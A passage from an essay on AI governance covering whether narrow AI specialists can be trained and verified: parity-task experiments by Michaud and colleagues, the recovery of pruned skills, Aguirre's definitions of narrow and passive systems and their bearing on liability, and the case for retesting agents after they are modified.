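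Developers may also be unable to train a strong specialist on its specialty alone. Michaud and colleagues gave small neural networks 64-digit strings of ones and zeros. The hard task was to tell whether 16 particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and each of four easy tasks was to do the same for four of those 16. None of 40 networks learned the hard task when trained on it alone, even after two billion examples. When the training also included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within the same total number of examples.

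This was a small but fair test of breadth, unlike the contests between chatbots and specialists, and broad training did better. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that developers can train many specialists narrowly. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need training on internet text.

### Whether a narrow system stays narrow

A developer who can't train a specialist from scratch could train a broad model and cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two separate groups of skills, removing the neurons that mattered least for the group they wanted to keep. The skills often overlapped inside the network, so a little retraining could bring back some of the ability they meant to remove. In their main example, extra training that pushed the network to rely on fewer neurons removed that ability more thoroughly. A developer who skipped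 this step could have sincerely but wrongly called the network narrow.

Narrowness is hard to verify because it is a claim about everything a system can't do. A tester can show that a model predicts protein structures by giving it proteins, but can't prove from a list of failed tasks that it will fail at the next one. People disagree even about known systems. Aguirre lists MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns games without being told the rules, as strong in generality, while the DeepMind grid puts AlphaZero in its Narrow column. Under Aguirre's rules, who pays for an accident could depend on how a disagreement like that is settled.

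The label can also go out of date, because other people may adapt a model to new tasks. Aguirre's definition of passive allows for this by requiring that a system remain unable to act on its own "even under modest modification", but his definition of narrow has no such clause and requires only a fixed, limited scope. He notes that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others. He also recommends joining tools, which could each be narrow, into larger systems that are both general and highly capable, provided that people keep strict control of the whole.

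Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for regularly reassessing agents in the setting where people use them. If a developer has claimed lower liability for a specialist because it is narrow, this would mean testing the specialist again whenever someone retrains it, gives it new tools or connects it to another system.
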